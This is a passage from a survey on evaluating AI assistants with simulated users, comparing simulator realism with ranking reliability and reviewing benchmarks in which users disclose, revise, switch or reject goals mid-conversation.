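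When simulated users change their goals in response to the assistant, two assistants will rarely face the same conversation, so an evaluator needs many runs for each and should report more than an average. At a minimum, the report should say how often the goal shifted with each assistant and how well the assistant did in the turns that followed. The frequency of shifts shows whether an assistant tends to provoke or prevent changes of mind. Comparing performance after the shifts is fair only if they were about equally difficult, which scheduling them ensures but a responsive user does not. Scheduled shifts are therefore better for testing how well assistants follow a revision, while responsive users are needed to test whether a better first answer would have made the revision unnecessary.

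## Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Tests with scheduled or responsive goal shifts are useful only if the simulated user is a good enough substitute for a real one. Researchers judge this by two different standards. Behavioural realism is how closely a simulated user's actions resemble those of real users. Tester reliability is how well a ranking of systems based on tests with simulated users agrees with a trusted ranking, usually one based on real users or on relevance judgments.

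A simulator can write like real users without judging assistants as they do, and vice versa. Suppose people and two simulated travellers try the same three travel assistants. The blunt simulator writes short, untidy messages like a person's but accepts 60% of itineraries at random. The polite simulator writes long messages full of thanks but checks each itinerary and rejects those with serious mistakes. The table gives invented acceptance rates.

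| Assistant | People | Blunt simulator | Polite simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Third | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The blunt simulator sounds like a person and matches people's average of 60%, but its scores don't distinguish between the assistants. The polite simulator clearly doesn't sound like a person and overrates every assistant, but it ranks all three correctly, so it is the better choice for a developer comparing assistants. Neither simulator reliably predicts how many customers will accept an itinerary.

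### Measuring both on search logs

*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured both properties for four simulators. Zerhoudi took real sessions from the 2014 Session Track and AOL's search logs, kept the result pages, and replaced the users' clicks with each simulator's. Two simulators were click models that took relevance into account. A third ignored relevance and clicked mostly near the top of the list. The fourth imitated how a language model might search, by looking further down the list and spending longer on each page.

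Zerhoudi measured realism by training a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. He also measured how much simulated and real clicks differed in depth, or how far down the results list they fell. To measure reliability, he had the simulators rank ten artificial search systems and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each ranking with one based on relevance judgments.

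| Simulator | AUC, TREC | Click-depth distance, TREC | $\tau$, TREC | AUC, AOL | Click-depth distance, AOL | $\tau$, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based click model | 0.577 | 0.117 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.197 | 0.822 |
| Click model that stops when satisfied | 0.768 | 0.203 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.013 | 1.000 |
| Ignores relevance | 0.747 | 0.154 | −0.067 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| Language-model stand-in | 0.804 | 0.211 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.090 | 0.956 |

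On the AOL logs, the classifier detected the position-based model and the simulator that ignores relevance about equally well, even though the position-based model ranked the systems well and the other simulator was useless for ranking them. Across 48 configurations (four simulators, two sets of logs and six random seeds), the classifier's score had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement on rankings. Click-depth distance correlated more strongly, at −0.43, so simulators whose clicks fell at more realistic depths tended to rank systems more accurately, but it explained only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

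Click depth's advantage as a predictor of reliability may not carry over to other simulators. It predicted reliability on the AOL logs largely because the simulator that ignores relevance also had the least realistic clicks there. On the TREC sessions, that simulator's clicks were closer to people's than those of two much more reliable simulators, and no distance measure significantly predicted reliability. The 48 configurations are also less evidence than they seem, because they reuse the same four simulators. Zerhoudi concludes that realism is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. His own results count against realism being necessary, since the language-model simulator was the least realistic on the TREC sessions but gave the best ranking.

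His test was also fairly easy. The ten systems differed only in how much random noise he had mixed into the correct relevance grades, and the fourth simulator wasn't a language model. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) instead took 467 conversations between real people and nine real movie recommenders, and ranked the recommenders by how often people said they were satisfied. They then had simulated users talk to the same recommenders and ranked the recommenders again by the number of accepted recommendations per turn.

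The ranking from a simulated user based on a language model agreed with people's satisfaction at a $\tau$ of 0.366, so it put about two thirds of the pairs in the right order. The ranking from an agenda-based simulated user, which works through a stack of things to say, reached only 0.143. The same scoring formula applied to the real conversations agreed with satisfaction at 0.78, so the formula was not the main problem. The language model compared versions of one recommender better than it compared different designs.

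### People in place of tau-bench's simulated customers

The largest comparison for AI agents comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from tau-bench, the customer-service test, with three people per task. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, then served 31 simulated customers. The researchers combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

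$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ terms cover style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several behaviours. If a behaviour has rate $M$ among simulated customers and $H$ among people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's had three words or fewer, which gives a score of about 7. Politeness markers appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. ECE (expected calibration error) is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, averaged over five bands of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulators' survey ratings of the agent match people's.

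The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In one task, a customer returning an air purifier is asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed only those and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely suggested another way to proceed.

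This cooperation made the agent look better. By tau-bench's database check, it completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its completion rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with four models trained for simulation or humanlike behaviour. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions. Simulated users can therefore lead an evaluation to overstate or understate how well an agent performs with real ones.

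On 50 tasks, the researchers also tried to make GPT-5-mini more humanlike by telling it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

These results are strong evidence about realism and inflated success rates, at least for people playing assigned customers. They provide little evidence about tester reliability, because the participants talked to only one agent. If simulated customers raise every agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points, the agents' ranking won't change. A low USI can also reflect details that may hardly affect the agent, such as how often customers use dashes.

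### Why SimulatorArena reached a more hopeful result

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested reliability more directly. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine assistants to solve maths problems or write documents such as emails and blog posts. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

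With a basic prompt, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The researchers then gave the simulator a profile of each original user, covering traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and, for documents, what they liked. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated maths conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

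This is compatible with the tau-bench study, because Dou and colleagues mainly asked whether simulated and real users favour the same assistants. A simulator can agree with real users on that while making all the assistants look too good, like the polite traveller. Their profiles were also much more detailed than a general instruction to be vague or impatient. The researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was about to re-enact, so it described how that particular person had behaved. The simulator still wrote longer messages than people did. In the maths task, its messages averaged 23.5 words, compared with 15.5 for people, though with the basic prompt they had averaged almost 90.

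The correlations also overstate how dependable the simulator would be for a single conversation, because Dou and colleagues calculated them from 27 averages, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all but two weak assistants, so those two may account for much of the agreement between the simulator and people. An evaluator comparing several good assistants could get a less reliable ranking.

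*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) later compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately, but another behaved more like the original users, so researchers who want both accurate rankings and realistic behavior will have to test for each.

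### Models trained to write as users

Many of these differences may arise because developers train language models to be helpful assistants. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and 85 simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with about 25% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with about 14% for people. The tasks and assistants weren't identical for the two groups, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

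Naous and colleagues trained models to write the user's side of a conversation by reversing the roles in 384,000 existing conversations, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators, including one of these models, UserLM-8b, with real users on coding and writing tasks.

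Mehri and colleagues had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, and then grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$, $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones, and $M(c)$ is the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

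The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, while two groups of real users with similar goals differed from each other by 0.028 and 0.020. UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing, but its training data included some of the conversations used in the test. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for some conversations and GPT-5.4 for others reduced the coding gap to 0.226, which suggests that a single model doesn't cover the variety of real users.

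UserLM-8b did badly on tau-bench, where a customer must follow detailed instructions. Its USI was 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A newer version, UserLM-2.0, stays closer to the task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while ordinary prompted models revealed much more. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the human pattern and had revealed 90% by the end of the conversation. People were still more concise than any simulator tested.

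A simulator that behaves realistically with a good assistant may not do so with a bad one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording people using both a good recommender and a deliberately bad one, then checking whether simulators responded as people did to behaviour new to the simulators. None was fully realistic, but those built from data on real users adapted more realistically than one that only had a prompt. This test matters for goal shifts because poor results are one reason people change what they ask for.

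### Simulators that lose the goal

Simulators also sometimes stop pursuing the goal the evaluator gave them. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of language models playing users, and proposes tracking the simulated user's progress towards the goal throughout the conversation. Training on real conversations doesn't necessarily help. In the UserLM-2.0 study, 18.6% to 50.5% of turns were "empty" for most of the fine-tuned simulators, compared with 6.9% for real users. The researchers took the higher rates as a sign that the simulators were going off script.

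Existing checks on simulated users can miss even a complete change of goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as replacing the goal, dropping requirements or approving broken work. They tested whether three published sets of measures gave the faulty conversations lower scores. Each set detected only five or six of the faults, and two of the three missed the replaced goal. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive because they had also chosen the faults. Their best measure for single conversations scored the simulator with the wrong goal below the unaltered one in only about two thirds of comparisons.

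The unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users did. Making it end conversations too early, before checking the work, brought their length closer to the human average. An evaluator who looked only at length would have judged the faulty simulator more realistic and preferred it.

Keeping a simulator on its goal makes it less useful for studying changes of mind. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count replacing the original goal as major drift. That makes sense for a simulator meant to represent a particular person's session, but the real person might also have changed the goal given the new assistant's replies. A simulator tuned to avoid all such drift would be dependable when the evaluator schedules the goal change in advance, but poor at changing its goal in response to what the assistant says.

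### Do simulators change their minds as people do?

No published study appears to have tested whether simulated users change their goals as often, as vaguely and for the same reasons as people do. The closest evidence suggests they may not. Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to refine a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The simulated users also almost never criticised a reply. A user who asks for everything at once and likes every reply has little reason to change goals during the conversation.

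The tau-bench study did count "pivots", but these aren't the same as goal shifts. The researchers searched messages for phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought", and found them in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. One example is a simulated customer who offers an email address after another way of identifying the order has failed, but still wants the same thing. On the 50 tasks used to test the new prompt, pivots were less common in GPT-5-mini's messages (8%) than in people's (12%).

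Other designs remove the information needed for a comparison. Mehri and colleagues gave each simulator one goal, extracted by a language model from the entire real conversation. If a real traveller had started with May and moved to June, that summary might mention only June, or both months at once. Either way, the simulator would have June in its goal from the start, rather than arriving at it during the conversation. A profile taken from a finished conversation creates the same problem.

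Researchers who script changes avoid this problem, but they decide in advance what changes and when. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that 96 of 100 sampled simulated messages faithfully carried out the scheduled change. The simulator can therefore follow the script, but this result doesn't show whether people would change their goals in the same way. Tack and colleagues start from a benchmark problem and invent earlier versions of the goal that could have led to it. The simulator in *MIMESIS* can produce a goal shift on request, but that doesn't show how often people change their goals.

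Real search logs could help answer part of the question. In *Sim4IA-Bench*, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) suggest using the sessions from the Sim4IA workshop to study how a searcher's intent drifts. But they selected those sessions for coherence, so task switches are probably less common in them than in ordinary searching. Logs also don't record why someone changed a query.

For now, evaluators have more reason to trust simulated users for comparing how assistants handle scheduled goal changes than for estimating how often real users will change their minds. Even in those comparisons, simulated users may word the change in a way that is too easy to understand. A simulated traveller might write, "Please change the dates to June and keep everything else the same," when a real one would write, "hmm, later maybe?"

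A direct comparison of simulated and real users would need people with plans of their own. Researchers could recruit people who are about to book a trip and have them write down what they want before they start. Each person would use one of several assistants, chosen at random, and afterwards mark in the transcript where their goal changed and why. Asking during the conversation would rely less on memory, but the questions might prompt people to reconsider their goals. The simulators would use the same assistants and receive only the notes written beforehand, so they couldn't know in advance how each person's goal would change.

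The researchers could then count revisions, task switches and rejected proposals per conversation. Judges who don't know which users are real could grade how clearly each user expressed the change. To compare reasons, the researchers would also have to vary something that might cause a shift. For example, half the travellers could see expensive fares for May and the other half cheap ones. The effect on goal shifts would be

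$$\Delta = P(\text{move to June} \mid \text{expensive May}) - P(\text{move to June} \mid \text{cheap May})$$

Suppose 40% of people move to June when May is expensive and 10% when it is cheap, while 25% of simulated travellers move in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, 25% of each group moves overall, so comparing overall rates would miss that the simulators don't respond to the price. The difference is visible in $\Delta$, which is 0.30 for people and 0 for the simulators.

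The same study could test how reliable simulators are as testers by ranking the assistants on how well they handled the turns after each goal change, once with real users and once with simulators. Repeating the ranking with a second group of real users would show how much agreement to expect between two human groups.

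## Experiments that change the goal and check the final answer

Several research groups have built experiments in which simulated users change their goals on a schedule. The researchers spread a benchmark problem with a known answer over a conversation and have a program check the assistant's answer, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was good. The method grew out of an experiment in which the user's goal stayed the same.

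### One task spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 benchmark problems into short pieces called shards. One maths problem asks how much profit Josh made after buying a house for $80,000, spending $50,000 on repairs and raising its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says that a friend sold his home and asks what profit he made, then gives the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers didn't tell the assistant that more information was coming.

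The researchers ran every problem ten times on each of 15 models. The problems covered programming, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, table captions and document summaries. When a problem arrived in pieces over several messages, the models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole problem in one message. When they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

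Conversation reduced the models' consistency more than their ability. For each problem, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower in conversation, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models often answered before they had enough information, guessed the missing details, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers.

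The true drop may be larger than 39%, because Laban and colleagues credited the best answer a model gave at any turn, so a lucky early guess counted as a success. They also expected real conversations to go worse, because people are less orderly than their simulated user. That is less certain, since a person who sees a wrong answer can point it out, while the simulated user mostly supplied the next piece of information. The researchers call the experiment a stress test.

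The experiment tests only disclosure. Josh's house cost $80,000 from the start, whether or not the user had mentioned it, so the goal and the correct answer are the same at every turn. The assistant may have to abandon its own guesses, but never anything the user said. The first version of the paper, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), also included a translation task, in which two models received a German document two sentences at a time. They translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing what came before.

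The work won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed the age of the models but thought the conclusions still applied (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). A retest partly supports that view. Laban's team found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Laban expected steeper losses with users who change their minds.

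### Building a conversation backwards

Testing that prediction raises a practical problem. If the user changes the goal halfway through, the benchmark's answer no longer applies, and someone has to work out a new one. Tack, Laban and Neville avoided this by making the benchmark problem the end of the conversation and inventing the turns that led up to it. Tack and colleagues proceed in five steps:

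1. GPT 5.1 extracts the task and its requirements from the benchmark problem. These become the user's goal at the last turn.
2. For each revision, it invents an earlier value for one requirement.
3. For each task switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some requirements with the final one.
4. A scheduler spreads these moves over the turns. Every invented value has to appear before its correction, and the user has to finish describing one task before starting another.
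5. A program turns each move into a user message.

In one database problem, the question is how many account holders in the district of Sokolov are women born before 1950. A conversation leading to that question could go as follows.

| Turn | What the user does | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a list of account holders in Sokolov | Opening request |
| 2 | Limits it to people born before 1940 | Disclosure |
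| 3 | Corrects the year to 1950 | Revision |
| 4 | Asks for a count instead of a list | Task switch |
| 5 | Limits it to women | Disclosure |

After turn 5, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the benchmark's own program can check the assistant's last answer. GPT 5.1 also screens each conversation to make sure details invented for the earlier tasks don't alter the final answer.

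In the main experiment, each conversation had two disclosures, two revisions and two task switches after the opening request. For five of the nine models, the table shows accuracy when the model received the whole problem in one message, followed by accuracy at the end of the conversation.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
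| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |

The maths results are the most convincing. They rest on 200 problems, and GPT 5.5 solved 37 fewer of them in conversation, far more than chance would explain. These are grade-school word problems that the models almost never get wrong when given the whole problem at once. The other columns rest on 100 database problems, 100 research questions and only 50 software repairs, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Gemini's two-point drop on software repair, for example, amounts to a single task. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no drop on software repair, though it lost more than half its accuracy on web research.

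GPT 5.1's zero on software repair needs a different explanation, as do the zeros of Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, which are not in the table. Agents in this test could make up to 100 tool calls per turn, for example to search files or run code, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents reached this limit. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and most of the rest searched it. But the researchers had doubled the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached 100 calls more readily, and neither scored zero. An agent that runs out of calls has failed, but not necessarily because it lost track of what the user wanted, and a higher limit might have changed the ranking.

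### Which changes do the damage

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two disclosures | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
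| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

In maths and database queries, task switches lowered scores more than the other changes did, while revisions alone lowered them very little. The researchers describe switches as consistently the hardest change, but for GPT 5.5 that isn't true in web research, where disclosures lowered scores most, or in software repair. Oddly, the model scored higher on database queries with all six changes than with two switches alone. With 100 problems, a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

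Task switches are difficult partly because the model has to work out what the user now wants. The researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal after each turn of the maths conversations, and a separate model checked its answers. When the goal changed twice in the same way, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time for disclosures and 96% for revisions, but only 82% for task switches. The earlier tasks may also distract the model with invented facts that are irrelevant to the final question. Giving a model the same facts in a single message would show how much harm they do by themselves, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

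Conversations with more changes are also longer, so the researchers tested whether length alone lowered accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the maths problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. When the user repeated earlier messages to extend these conversations to seven turns, accuracy was 87.5%. With two changes of each kind over seven turns, it was 82.0%. The repeated turns did not lower accuracy. The evidence that the extra changes did is weaker, because the drop from 87.5% to 82.0% amounts to 11 problems out of 200. Repeating a message also reminds the model of a requirement, which could hide some of the harm done by a longer conversation.

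Extra reasoning didn't help either. On maths, GPT 5.1 scored 82% with its reasoning mode on and 83% with it off.

### A change the user accepts or rejects

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a test built around rejected proposals, which Tack and colleagues had left out. The test uses 414 of the split problems from Laban and colleagues' collection, with four matching conversations written for each. In one problem, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. Its four conversations differ only after the user mentions the four bags.

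| Version | What the user does next | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Carries on with the remaining details | $300 |
| Neutral | Asks two questions about how the number of bags matters | $300 |
| Revised | Suggests two bags, then accepts the change | $150 |
| Retained | Suggests two bags, then rejects the change | $300 |

In the last three versions, the user then gives any remaining details, and a program checks only the final reply. The researchers also wrote single-message versions. One states the revised problem directly, while others state the original problem and then add the suggestion and the decision. The table gives mean accuracy over eight models.

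| Version | Conversation | One message |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.4% | 91.7% |
| Neutral | 51.0% | not tested |
| Revised | 49.9% | 85.1% (90.9% if stated directly) |
| Retained | 47.4% | 84.2% |

The largest difference, 36.3 points, is between giving the original problem in one message and spreading it over a conversation. This probably overstates the harm from revealing the problem gradually, because it includes any harm from the rewording. The researchers didn't repeat Laban and colleagues' check of giving the pieces together as a list. The database results also look suspicious. Five of the eight models, from the mid-sized Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems in the original conversation. When models of such different ability get nearly the same score, the most likely reason is that many of the split problems are ambiguous or that the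 checker rejects reasonable answers. Neither flaw should affect comparisons between the four conversations much, since all four use the same pieces and the same checker.

The neutral version scored 4.4 points below the original, although the user's questions changed nothing. This seems to conflict with Tack and colleagues' finding that repeated messages did no harm. The results may differ because a repeated message restates a requirement, whereas Chen and colleagues made sure that their neutral questions didn't mention the value, so the assistant got more conversation without a reminder.

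### Why the rejected change is the most informative

The retained version scored 3.6 points below the neutral one and 8.1 below the original. The user's goal and the correct answer are the same in all three, and an assistant could succeed in the retained version by ignoring the two extra messages. The lower score there means that mentioning a change lowered performance even though the user never adopted it. The revised version is harder to interpret, because an assistant can fail it by missing the change or by making a mistake on the new problem. The new problems seem barely more difficult, since the models solved 90.9% of them in the direct version.

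An evaluator should report the scores on rejected changes and on revisions together, because only an assistant that follows the user's current goal does well on both. Assistant B, which kept answering the traveller's first request, would never be misled by a rejected proposal, but it would fail every revision. An assistant that adopts every value the user mentions would handle the revisions but fail when the user rejects a change.

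Chen and colleagues looked for signs that models were still using requirements that had been rejected or replaced. They examined new errors from ten models, meaning cases where a model got the original version of a problem right and another version wrong. The rejected value appeared in 446 of the 748 new errors after a rejection (60%), and the replaced value appeared in 201 of the 649 new errors after an accepted change (31%). In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and put the difference between their earnings at $8 instead of $6. In another problem, the user accepted a rise in a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20%.

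These examples show clear mistakes about the current goal, but the 60% doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. The researchers searched the whole reply, including explanations, so a reply that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it would also count. They also don't report how often the rejected value appeared in correct replies, which readers would need to interpret how often it appeared in wrong ones.

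More surprisingly, adding a rejected change to the end of a complete problem in a single message lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, almost as much as the 8.1 points in conversation. A withdrawn requirement can therefore mislead models even when one message contains the whole request. Developers could detect much of this weakness with a quick single-message test before running any conversations.

The averages hide wide differences between models. The next table pools each model's results over all 414 problems.

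| Model | Original | Neutral | Revised | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 31.9% | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.8% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56.8% | 48.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.4% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.3% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
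| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |

Qwen3 8B scored more than 18 points lower when the conversation included rejected changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 lost only two or three points. GPT-5.6 Luna lost nine, so the problem isn't confined to small models. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better with accepted changes than with none, and on maths it did at least as well in each of the other three versions as in the original.

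Harmless questions lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores more than rejected changes did, mainly because of the programming problems. Claude solved 88 of 100 programming problems in the original version and 58 in the neutral version with harmless questions, while Gemini fell from 99 to 68. Gemini solved only 44 after accepted changes. In every programming problem, the requirement under discussion was the name of a function, so these results show how models handle renaming but are weak evidence of how they handle other changes to a program.

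The researchers also tested repeated rejections. Four smaller open models averaged 47.6% with no extra messages, 32.2% after one rejected change and 26.8% after four. After four rounds of neutral questions, they averaged 39.5%. A traveller who considers Porto, Madrid and Seville before staying with Lisbon may therefore get worse answers from such an assistant than one who asks many questions about Lisbon.

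### Attempts to fix the problem

The simplest remedy is to repeat what the user has already said. On four of the six tasks, Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the whole problem in one message and 59.1% with the pieces spread over a conversation. The score rose to 65.3% when the user repeated every earlier piece in each new message, and to 76.6% when a final message restated everything, but a real user would have to know which message would be the last. Warning the model that the conversation might be incomplete added about one point across tasks.

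Repeating everything is less suitable when the goal changes, because it repeats outdated requirements too. Tack and colleagues tried two alternatives with GPT 5.5 on database queries. In one, they asked the model to list the conditions that still applied and then answer. In the other, each message restated the current goal and left out anything the user had replaced. Both helped, and with two task switches the second raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. Neither reached the 80% that the model scored when it received the whole problem in one message, which suggests that old material can interfere even when the model has the right goal. But a five-point gap on 100 problems is weak evidence. The restated goals also came from the simulator's records, whereas a real assistant would have to work them out from the conversation.

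Laban and colleagues suggest that users instead ask the assistant to summarise all the requests so far, then paste the summary into a new conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested a related idea with assistants that search for documents before answering. Consolidating the conversation fully closed the gap for some search methods, and at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy without this step. But the questions in that test were only split up, never changed. When the goal changes, a summary helps only if it leaves out the requests the user has abandoned.

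Training has produced larger gains. Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on maths conversations built with their method, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy in such conversations rose from 64% to 76% in fewer than 50 training steps, and its accuracy on single messages didn't fall.

Chen and colleagues used two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives one message stating the task as it stands after the user's decision, while the "student" receives the whole conversation. The student is trained to choose the words in its final answer as the teacher would. The teacher's message specifies four bags of onions after a rejection and two after an acceptance. Across four models, average accuracy on the four kinds of conversation rose from 40.3% to 51.1%.

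Most of that gain has little to do with goal shifts, because the method mostly taught models to combine information from several messages. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 59.4% in the original version and from 31.5% to 38.6% after a rejected change, so the gap between the two grew from 14.6 to 20.9 points. Ordinary training on the teacher's written answers did about as well on rejected changes, with 39.1%. On maths problems with a rejected change, the trained Qwen3 8B fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

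*StateWise* (2026) suggests one reason why rejected changes are hard to train for. It found that training models to follow requirements given in a single message made them stick to current requirements more firmly, but also made them go back more often to requirements the user had withdrawn. Its own training examples therefore include requirements that the user amends or withdraws.

### Tests of newer models

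*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra, on 72 software repairs. A simulated developer describes a bug, often vaguely and sometimes with a wrong guess about its cause, and reveals more as the work goes on. The program's tests run after every turn, so the evaluators can see when each agent succeeds.

| Agent | Solved after 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 8 turns |
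|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |

The ranking after one turn is almost the reverse of the ranking after eight, but only four tasks separate first from third in the final scores. Wu and colleagues also counted Claude Fable 5.1's refusals of some tasks as failures. The rising scores don't contradict Laban and colleagues, who compared giving models information over a conversation with giving it all at once. Here, the agents had more information and more attempts by turn 8.

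UserSWE mainly tests disclosure. In 22 of the tasks, the developer raises a second, related bug after the agent has fixed the first. This resembles a task switch, but the first fix has to keep working, so none of the developer's requests become outdated. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test these three models on revised or rejected goals. The drops that Tack and Chen and their colleagues measured may already be smaller in the newest models, but GPT-5.6 Luna's steady difficulty with rejected changes is a reason not to assume so.

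### What a correct final answer leaves out

Unlike most other tests of changing goals, experiments with a known final answer can be scored exactly, and their matched conversations show what caused a difference in results. If an assistant solves the onion problem in the original version and reliably fails in the retained one, the suggestion and its rejection must have caused the failure, because nothing else in the user's script has changed.

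A test that grades only the last reply ignores the assistant's earlier replies. Its score also can't show the assistant's recovery time, which is the number of turns it takes to act on a goal shift.

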